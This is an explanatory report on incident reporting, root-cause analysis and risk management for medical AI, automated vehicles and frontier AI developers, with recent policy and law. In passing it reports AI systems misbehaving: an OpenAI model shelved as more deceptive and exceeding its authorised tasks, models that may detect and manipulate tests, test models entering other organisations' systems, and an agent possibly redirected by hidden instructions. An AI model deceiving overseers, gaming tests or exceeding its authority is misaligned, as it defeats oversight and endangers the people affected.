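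Ren and colleagues searched for the 43 recalled devices in both the FDA's database and the safety notices that regulators in 18 European countries publish, and found no relevant entry for 22 of them. They may have missed some entries because they matched records by company and product names, but a hospital watching these databases would probably have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

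### Crash reports without miles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began collecting crash reports for automated vehicles in June 2021. Its order applies to companies that make or operate driverless cars, and to makers of cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. They must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't omit a crash just because the software handed control back to the driver a second earlier.

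An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the order. Companies got five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report a minor crash involving a driverless car only if the damage was likely to exceed $1,000. A fall in reports after that date may therefore reflect the new rules instead of safer cars.

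The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Suppose one fleet reports 60 crashes and another reports 15. If the first drove 20 million miles and the second 2 million, the rates are

60 / 20 = 3 and 15 / 2 = 7.5 crashes per million miles.

The fleet with four times as many crashes has less than half the crash rate of the other. Companies also differ in how many of their cars' crashes they learn about. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of crashes that another would hear about only if the owner complained.

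Some operators, including Waymo, publish their mileage voluntarily. For the others, researchers can use a method from ordinary road safety and compare the crashes a fleet's cars caused with the crashes in which another driver hit them. Cars that drive more will be hit more often, so the number of times a fleet's cars were hit is a rough substitute for mileage. Among all two-car crashes with one driver at fault, the ratio of drivers at fault to drivers not at fault is one to one. If a fleet's cars caused 10 such crashes and were hit in 40, they seem to cause fewer crashes than average for their mileage. But the method fails if the software brakes abruptly for no reason and drivers behind run into the car, because these crashes would count as the other driver's fault and make the fleet look safer.

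The reports are useful for finding hazards even without a rate. Five reports of cars failing to stop for a school bus are a good reason to test that situation, however many miles the fleet has driven.

### Cases collected from the press

Two public collections of incidents cover all kinds of AI. Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database for its editors to review, and the database ranks its most active contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The OECD's monitor scans news from reputable media for cases, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Both therefore depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

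Counting adverse events from news reports can badly distort how common they seem. Suppose that newspapers report half of all injuries involving driverless taxis but only one in 1,000 injuries from missed X-ray findings. If there are 10 taxi injuries and 5,000 X-ray injuries, each group produces five news stories, and the two problems look equally common. Cases in which nobody realises that software was involved will not appear. The totals also rise when editors become more interested in AI, even if the products have not become more dangerous.

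The collections also have no settled way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether the same failure in many places is one incident or many. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every case, so even the proportions of different kinds of harm are unreliable.

A maker can still use these collections for ideas. Someone on the X-ray team could read the medical cases every few months and ask whether each one could happen with their own product.

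### Detecting an event and deciding how urgent it is

Public records cannot replace a maker's own review of events. In a hypothetical case, a radiologist opens a chest X-ray at 3 p.m. that was taken at 8.40 that morning, and finds a collapsed lung that the software has not flagged. The patient has not been harmed, so this is a near miss.

No automated monitor could have detected it, because the software treated the image as normal. This limitation is common even in services with far more monitoring than a hospital has. In a study of incidents in cloud services that run generative AI, people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents (Yan and colleagues, 2025, as cited by Sidhu and colleagues). The plan should therefore give staff a quick way to report, such as a button beside the X-ray image that saves the case and notifies the software's maker.

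Somebody then has to decide how urgent the report is. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no standard system for this, so the plan has to define one. For example:

| Priority | When it applies | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | a death or serious injury, or a fault that may be endangering other patients now | switch off the function or go back to the previous version the same day |
| Prompt | a close call with a new or unexplained cause | start a review within a week |
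| Routine | a miss of a kind the plan already expects | count it, and look for patterns each month |

The decision should depend on how bad the event could have been and how far the fault could spread, not on how the event turned out. A faulty version of the X-ray software endangers patients at every hospital that has installed it, unlike a sticking valve in one infusion pump, which affects only that pump's patients.

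The maker can't investigate every miss in depth, since it expects about 36 a month from this hospital alone. A quick first test is to run the same image through the previous version of the software. If both versions miss it, the event is probably routine. In this case the current version gives the image a score of 0.31, below the threshold of 0.5, but the previous version gives it 0.74. That suggests a fault in the update, which may affect every customer, so the maker treats the event as immediate.

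### Keeping the evidence

The test was possible only because the hospital had kept the image and the maker had kept the old version. After an event, the reviewers need:

- the image exactly as the software received it, with its score and the threshold;
- the versions of the model and the surrounding software, their settings, and the dates of any changes;
- the times at which the image arrived, the software scored it, an alert went out and somebody opened it;
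- what each person did, and what they could see on the screen when they did it;
- the safeguards that were supposed to be in place, such as the staffing rota, and who had approved them.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend logs that have restricted access and reveal any tampering. They also acknowledge that keeping more data increases the risk to privacy, because a leak would expose more. One compromise is to delete most images after a fixed period and keep those linked to a report for longer. The fixed period has to be longer than the time a diagnosis takes to reach the maker. If a hospital confirms its cases at the end of each month but the software deletes images after two weeks, the evidence for many misses will be gone before anyone knows about them.

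### What the record should contain

Sidhu and colleagues compare several incident report designs and offer their own template, published in July 2026. The other two designs below come from the OECD, which proposed 29 criteria in 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| | OECD | CSET | Template by Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | context of use, autonomy, whether several systems interacted | detailed technical documents on the model and its data | model name and version, intended and actual use, autonomy, known safeguards |
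| Harm | type, severity and the groups affected, such as children or businesses | also how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it | type, and the numbers of users and other people affected |
| Cause | direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as over-reliance, misuse and human error | detailed categories from the start | suspected factors, including the organisation and gaps in its policies |

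The template is the most practical of the three for a first report. A reporter marks each date and number as known, estimated or unknown, and can correct it in a follow-up report under the same incident number. The template separates the description of what the system did from the suspected causes, because an early guess at the cause, such as a radiologist writing "the model was confused by the patient's pacemaker" on the first day, can bias everyone who reads the report.

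The template's form for initial and follow-up reports has no place to record what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed, where the evidence is saved, or what corrective action was taken. A product's own record needs all three, along with a denominator, which the form also lacks. For example, the maker of the X-ray software should record how many images each version processed that month, so that it can calculate the rates that researchers cannot get from the FDA's reports.

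### Finding the causes

In root-cause analysis, reviewers start from the event and keep asking why until they reach something that the organisation can change. Here they first ask whether the 8.40 image was a freak case. They run all of the previous month's 180 confirmed collapsed lungs through both versions:

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds it | 124 | 20 |
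| Old version misses it | 4 | 32 |

The new version misses 52 and the old one 36. The new version's total is only just over the monthly limit of 50, but comparing the two versions on the same images gives much stronger evidence that the new one is worse. They disagree on 24 images, and the old version is right on 20 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 650 tries.

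Most of the 20 are unusually wide images. The update trims every image to a standard shape before scoring it, which cuts off the edge of the lung in wide ones. The reviewers then ask why the maker's tests did not reveal this, and find that the test set contained almost no wide images. They also ask why the patient waited six hours when the hospital had an alert for unread images.

AI agents are harder to investigate. These are systems that carry out a task in several steps, using other software as they go. The X-ray model gives the same image the same score every time, but an agent may act differently when reviewers repeat the request, so they depend much more on records of what it did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) developed a framework for such cases. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it draws on the study of human error, sorts causes into three groups and specifies the logs and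 system information that an investigator needs. Suppose a hospital asks a scheduling agent to cancel one ward's scans and it cancels the scans of every ward with the same number across several sites:

| Group | Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System | training that rewarded finishing the task over checking it | the developer's training records |
| Context | permission to cancel scans at every site, or a hostile instruction hidden in a document | the permissions and everything the agent read |
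| Cognitive error | a misreading of "ward 5" | a log of each step |

The framework gives reviewers a list of causes they might otherwise overlook. Only the developer has the training records, so the hospital cannot examine the first group by itself, and the contract should require the developer to help. Reviewers should also be careful with the cognitive group, because an agent's written explanation of an action may not describe what caused the action.

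Reviewers can use the framework to find the agent's part in the event, but they still need root-cause analysis for questions about the organisation, such as who gave the agent access to every site and why nobody noticed the cancellations for an hour.

### When a review ends with "human error"

The log for the X-ray case shows that the alert for unread images went off at 9.40 and that a radiologist dismissed it. A hurried reviewer would stop here, record human error and send the radiologist a reminder.

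Critics of incident reviews object that too many end by blaming the user. Manufacturers have a reason to do this, and they often investigate their own products. They filed 241 of the 266 early reports about AI devices. Babic and colleagues describe a false negative from a heart test, after which the patient developed serious chest pain and needed urgent care. The company attributed the result to an analyst's mistake, not to the software. That may well be correct, but if the test depends on an analyst, the analyst's mistakes are among the product's hazards. The user of the glucose meter who got a false result from an expired strip also made a mistake, but the maker could still ask whether the meter could reject expired strips.

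Reviewers can test a finding of human error by asking whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. In the X-ray case, the reviewers find that the alert went off 85 times during that shift and that radiologists on other shifts dismissed nine alerts in ten without opening the image. If the hospital replaced this radiologist, the next one would probably dismiss the alert too. The number of alerts is the cause that the hospital and the maker can change.

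A review can fault both the person and the organisation, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash. Defenders of individual blame have a point that some conduct is inexcusable, and that a review which always blames the system leaves nobody responsible. A sensible rule lets reviewers record human error as one step in the chain of events but also requires them to record what made the error likely and what will change. People other than the reviewers should handle any disciplinary question, or staff will stop reporting.

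Reviewers should be just as strict about excluding mistakes that had nothing to do with the event. IMDRF's guide gives the example of a powered wheelchair that reportedly rolled into a junction by itself. The investigators found that the owner had neglected to have the brakes serviced. The guide leaves this neglect out of the coding because it was not directly related to the root cause, which remained unknown.

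### Correcting the fault and checking the correction

The maker first checks that the old version works with the hospitals' current X-ray machines, then returns every hospital to it. This contains the danger but does not remove the cause. The corrective actions are to repair the trimming step, add wide images to the tests that every release must pass, and combine or drop the alerts that radiologists have no reason to act on. Reminding staff would be the weakest option, for the same reason that warnings come last among safeguards.

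Somebody then has to update the risk management file. Wide images become a known hazardous situation with a named owner, and the maker recalculates the risk. At the rates of delay and injury assumed earlier, 52 misses a month lead to

52 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1.3 injuries a month.

The hospital takes about 9,000 images a month, so the rate is about 1.4 per 10,000. The faulty version exceeded the plan's limit of 1 per 10,000, although nobody was hurt in the event that revealed the fault. The file should also record that the alert did not work as the original analysis had assumed.

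The last step is to check that the repair worked. Waiting to see whether the problem returns is a poor method, because the fault added only 16 misses a month, or about 0.4 injuries. Even if the repair had failed completely, the chance of a month with no extra injury would be about 67% (e^−0.4). By the rule of three, the hospital would need seven or eight months without one to be reasonably confident that the repair had worked.

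The maker can get an answer much sooner by running the repaired version on the saved images. It should also test wide images that the engineers have not seen, since the engineers may have fitted the repair to the 20 cases they studied. For the alerts, the hospital can measure how many radiologists now open the image instead of dismissing the message. The plan should require the reviewers to set the pass marks before these tests and to have someone other than the engineers judge the results. If the new version still misses more wide images than the old one, or radiologists still dismiss most alerts, the event stays open.

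## Safety levels and risk roles at developers of general-purpose models, 2023 to 2026

The maker of the X-ray software can judge a repair because it knows the software's purpose and can count the cases the software misses. Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have no comparable set of cases, because the same model may write an essay, fix a program and answer questions about viruses, and users find new purposes for it after its release. From 2023, several developers therefore based safety levels on what a model can do instead of on the probability of a specified harm.

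### Why developers grade capabilities

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often its model would enable a biological attack. In this invented example, experts put the number of serious attempts between 0.1 and 10 a year, and the chance that the model's help makes an attempt succeed between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The result could be anywhere from

0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 attacks a year,

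or from one in 100,000 years to one in ten. Almost any limit the developer might choose would fall inside that range, and it can't wait for an attack to supply better data.

Capabilities are easier to measure. Testers can find out in a few weeks how far the model helps a beginner through the necessary steps. If it helps, the developer assumes somebody will try to misuse it, much as the original medical software standard assumed software would fail. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds before release where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

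A test that asks a model each question only once can understate how dangerous the model is. If a model gets a difficult step right in 20% of attempts, a tester who asks once will usually see it fail. If the attempts are independent, someone who asks ten times will get at least one right answer with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, though they still have to recognise which answer is right.

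### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that determine how strictly laboratories contain dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which could provide some dangerous information but little that a search engine couldn't find. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later.

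An ASL starts from a threshold, a capability that triggers stricter safeguards, whereas a safety integrity level for machinery starts from a tolerable failure rate. Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, or sooner if their "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that point were 600 units, the warning would come at 100, so a model that passed at 99 could grow to 396 before the next test and still be below the danger point.

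This margin works only if developers can predict how capabilities grow. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques such as repeated attempts, and one round had finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In the second version of the policy, it dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval to six months.

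In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. It had not established that the model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. One set of safeguards controls use. In the plan that Anthropic had published, this set had four layers:

1. Access rules decide which users get fewer restrictions, for example for safety testing.
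2. Smaller models check requests and answers as they pass, and can block them.
3. Other models examine conversations afterwards in more detail.
4. Staff look for new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round the restrictions, and repair the weaknesses.

The layers are not fully independent, because a disguised request may get past several of the checking models at once. The other set of safeguards protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft.

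Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one. This is plausible, but the timing invites suspicion that Anthropic relaxed the standard to fit the product.

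### The policy in force in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the previous version it had committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. The new version dropped the pledge to pause, as Semafor reported. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still the current one on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do:

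| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons | keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | show that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | extend those protections to more uses | do the same for well-funded teams |
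| Could carry out sabotage where people rely heavily on it | report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and how staff monitor it | show that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research | log critical AI development work, use AI to check the logs, and fund ambitious security projects | protect models even against states and the company's own chief executive |

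Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It commits to delaying development if it clearly leads in highly capable models and can't make a strong case for safety, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched. ASLs now describe only the protections already in place. For future models, Anthropic considers a fixed list of controls too rigid and prefers a convincing argument that the risk is low.

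Anthropic says it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the rewrite, arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments.

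The defence is accurate, but it implies that the old pledge was weaker than it sounded. A medical device maker also chooses its own criteria, but a regulator can refuse the product. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The policy went through nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026.

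### A threshold met by expectation

The research threshold shows how hard such thresholds are to apply. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating research, with further acceleration likely. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. At double speed, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9²).

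In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only prevents progress from slowing. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI but instead stays constant, AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but there is no sign of the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's evidence. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress was running at 1.97 times the normal rate. In the policy's example, this is a gain of about 76 a year (9^1.97), compared with 81 (9^2) at twice the normal rate, a difference too small to matter much when the measurements are so uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible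 that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on expectations makes sense because by the time results show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*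 found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Anthropic had already finished one of the measures planned for this threshold, an automated system for finding jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October the system met the company's goal of at least matching the outsiders it pays to look for them. On 30 November the company went beyond the plan and paused the general release of new advanced models, as reported by Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The threshold concerns research inside the company, which a pause in releases does not by itself slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposes legal speed limits to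 prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The distinction is useful because a model can cause harm inside the company building it.

OpenAI has also loosened its rules. Before April 2025, it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rating already took safeguards into account. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar, which makes its limit depend on its least careful competitor.

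In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its separate document for legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, may define catastrophic risk differently. Staff who use both documents need to know which definition applies to a decision.

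Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers misuse, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that resist human control. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests and reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a relevant level. It also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

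### The missing limit of acceptable risk

An outsider cannot tell from any of these thresholds how much risk the company will accept. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its case on misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, in eight claims that use terms such as "low" and "very unlikely". One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%.

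Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose that developers set the tolerable risk first and derive paired thresholds from it, one for a measurable sign of danger and one for the strength of the safeguards. Suppose a developer will tolerate one catastrophe in 1,000 years from a given source. It estimates that a model which passes a certain test would cause 0.02 a year without safeguards. The safeguards must then stop 95% of them:

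0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 a year.

Nobody knows whether 0.02 is the right figure. If the true figure is 0.1, the top of the range in the earlier example, the same safeguards leave five times the tolerable risk. Defenders of capability thresholds can fairly object that such numbers look more precise than they are. But a developer that releases a model has already judged the remaining risk acceptable, and a written estimate at least lets others see and dispute that judgement.

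*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers' emerging practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. It sorts the open problems into a lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established frameworks, and poor implementation. Better science might narrow the range of estimates for attacks, but a company can state its risk tolerance without waiting for that science.

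Testing is also getting harder. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold required more subjective judgements than it would like, and it acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. The main advantage of capability levels is that developers can check whether a model has reached them, and this advantage is therefore weakest for the most capable models.

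### Four responsibilities in the EU code

Whoever makes these judgements needs someone with the standing to challenge them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Its Commitment 8 divides the work into four responsibilities, much like the three lines model with the board added:

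| Responsibility | Task | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | supervise how the company manages risk | a committee of the board |
| Ownership | manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | executives in charge of research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | help the risk owners and check their work | an executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | internal auditors, with outside reviewers where appropriate |

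In October 2026, the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published a guide to this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The guide interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose, and adds a checklist for allocating the four responsibilities. It also applies the EU law principles that duties should be proportionate and that a rule should have a practical effect.

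The code requires companies to give the people in risk roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without this requirement, a company could comply by appointing a chief risk officer who can't see the results of its model tests and so can't monitor its risks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the company's scaling policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations, so the same person helps make decisions and checks them. Anthropic limits this conflict by letting staff report to another executive, or to a board member if the report concerns the officer. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures. If Anthropic justifies a release largely by arguing that other companies' models already create similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the release.

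At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and recommends whether to release a model. The company's leaders can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

### A shelved release and three dismissals

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

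This is good evidence that safety findings could stop a commercially important release. It also shows a gap in capability levels: the reported problem was the model's behavior, so a plan needs pass marks for behavior as well as capability. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. To judge whether the company had kept to its standard, an outsider would need to know whether the later model had faced the same tests and pass marks.

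The second decision was to fire three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which OpenAI announced on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

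Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing an assigned job. Without seeing the rule and the messages, an outsider can't tell whether the company punished a leak or a disagreement. Either way, assurance may weaken, because outside reviewers depend on employees who know where to look, and those employees may now share less. A developer can reduce this risk by writing down in advance what staff may show an outside evaluator and who settles doubtful cases. If it later wants to dismiss someone over such contact, the board committee responsible for oversight should review the decision, because the evaluator may have been checking the work of the managers involved.

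## Reporting laws, test incidents and the dispute over near misses, 2024 to 2026

An outside evaluator sees only what a developer is willing to show. Reporting laws partly address this by requiring companies to tell an authority about their worst failures, but most apply only after someone has been harmed. In the summer of 2026, AI models under test at several companies got into other organisations' computer systems, apparently without injuring anyone, and it was unclear whether the companies had to report these incidents.

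### What the AI Act requires for high-risk products

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in an area listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit or policing. Others are high-risk because they are products that already need an outside body's approval under a law listed in Annex I, or because they help keep such products safe. The X-ray software would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs this approval.

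Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider has to identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce the risks until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and revise the analysis when use reveals new ones. It must also choose its test metrics and thresholds before testing. A maker that follows ISO 14971 already does most of this, and the Act allows it to combine the two processes, but it would have to add risks to fundamental rights to its analysis.

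Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the product's performance for as long as customers use it, following a written monitoring plan. The European Commission was supposed to impose a standard template for that plan, but under a 2026 amendment it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. A serious incident is an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The time limit depends on what happened:

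| Event | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement that affects people in several countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a connection between the system and the death. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

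The reporting period starts when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The Act separately requires deployers to inform the provider immediately, and to report to the authority if they cannot reach the provider. It is less clear whether a deployer's knowledge can start the provider's reporting period in other cases. If it can, a deployer that waits a week uses up nearly half of the provider's 15 days, so their contract should set a limit in hours for informing the provider.

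After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. While investigating, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider should therefore save a copy of the faulty version before starting repairs.

Companies have complained that the definition is too vague to build a reporting procedure on, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

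### Which dates moved

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed many duties for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. For the uses in Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

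The duty to report serious incidents still starts on 2 August 2026. The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, the requirements for such systems (including Article 9) and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the general starting date in the EU AI Act's *Article 113* applies to them.

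The reporting duty in Article 73 is formally in force, but it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not start until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, Article 73 probably applies to almost no systems. The amendment does not state this, and a court could disagree, but a provider that wants to be sure it complies can prepare its reporting procedure now with little effort.

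Products already on the market have longer to comply. If the maker of the X-ray software sells its first copy before August 2028, the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to that product until its design changes significantly. This gives makers a reason to put off a major improvement, or to hurry a new product out before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

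The amendment also removes machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including monitoring and incident reports, to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For other products, including medical devices, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements it will relax because existing product law already gives equal protection. These could include Article 9, so device makers may have fewer new duties than the Act sets out.

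### The narrower duty for medical devices

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Makers report deaths and injuries under the EU's medical-device regulation instead. Its deadlines are similar: 15 days in general, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 for a serious threat to public health.

This arrangement spares makers from reporting the same injury twice. It also has the advantage that the device regulation covers incidents that *might have led* to death or serious harm as well as those that did. The X-ray that waited from 8.40 until the afternoon could therefore be reportable although the patient was unharmed, because a faulty update had caused the miss and the delay could have been fatal. A similar near miss involving AI in a power station would not be a serious incident under the AI Act.

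The remaining duty under the AI Act concerns problems that staff are unlikely to notice in a single patient. For example, one version of the X-ray software finds 90% of men's collapsed lungs and 75% of women's. If that difference breaches EU law on equal treatment, the maker has to report it even if no patient has complained. Somebody has to compare results by sex to find it. With 90 confirmed cases in each sex per month, a gap this large would usually be distinguishable from chance within a month, and almost always within three.

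### General-purpose models, California and New York

Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, "without undue delay". The amendment did not postpone this duty, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

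California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event;
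- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers events without harm, and few near misses would fit it. For example, it would exclude a case where a model openly uses a gap in its restrictions.

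New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). New York amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and the two laws define an incident in broadly similar ways.

| Law | What to report | To whom | How fast | Events without harm |
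|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | serious incidents | national authority | 15, 10 or 2 days | no, unless they breach laws on rights |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | serious incidents | AI Office | without undue delay | no, unless they breach laws on rights |
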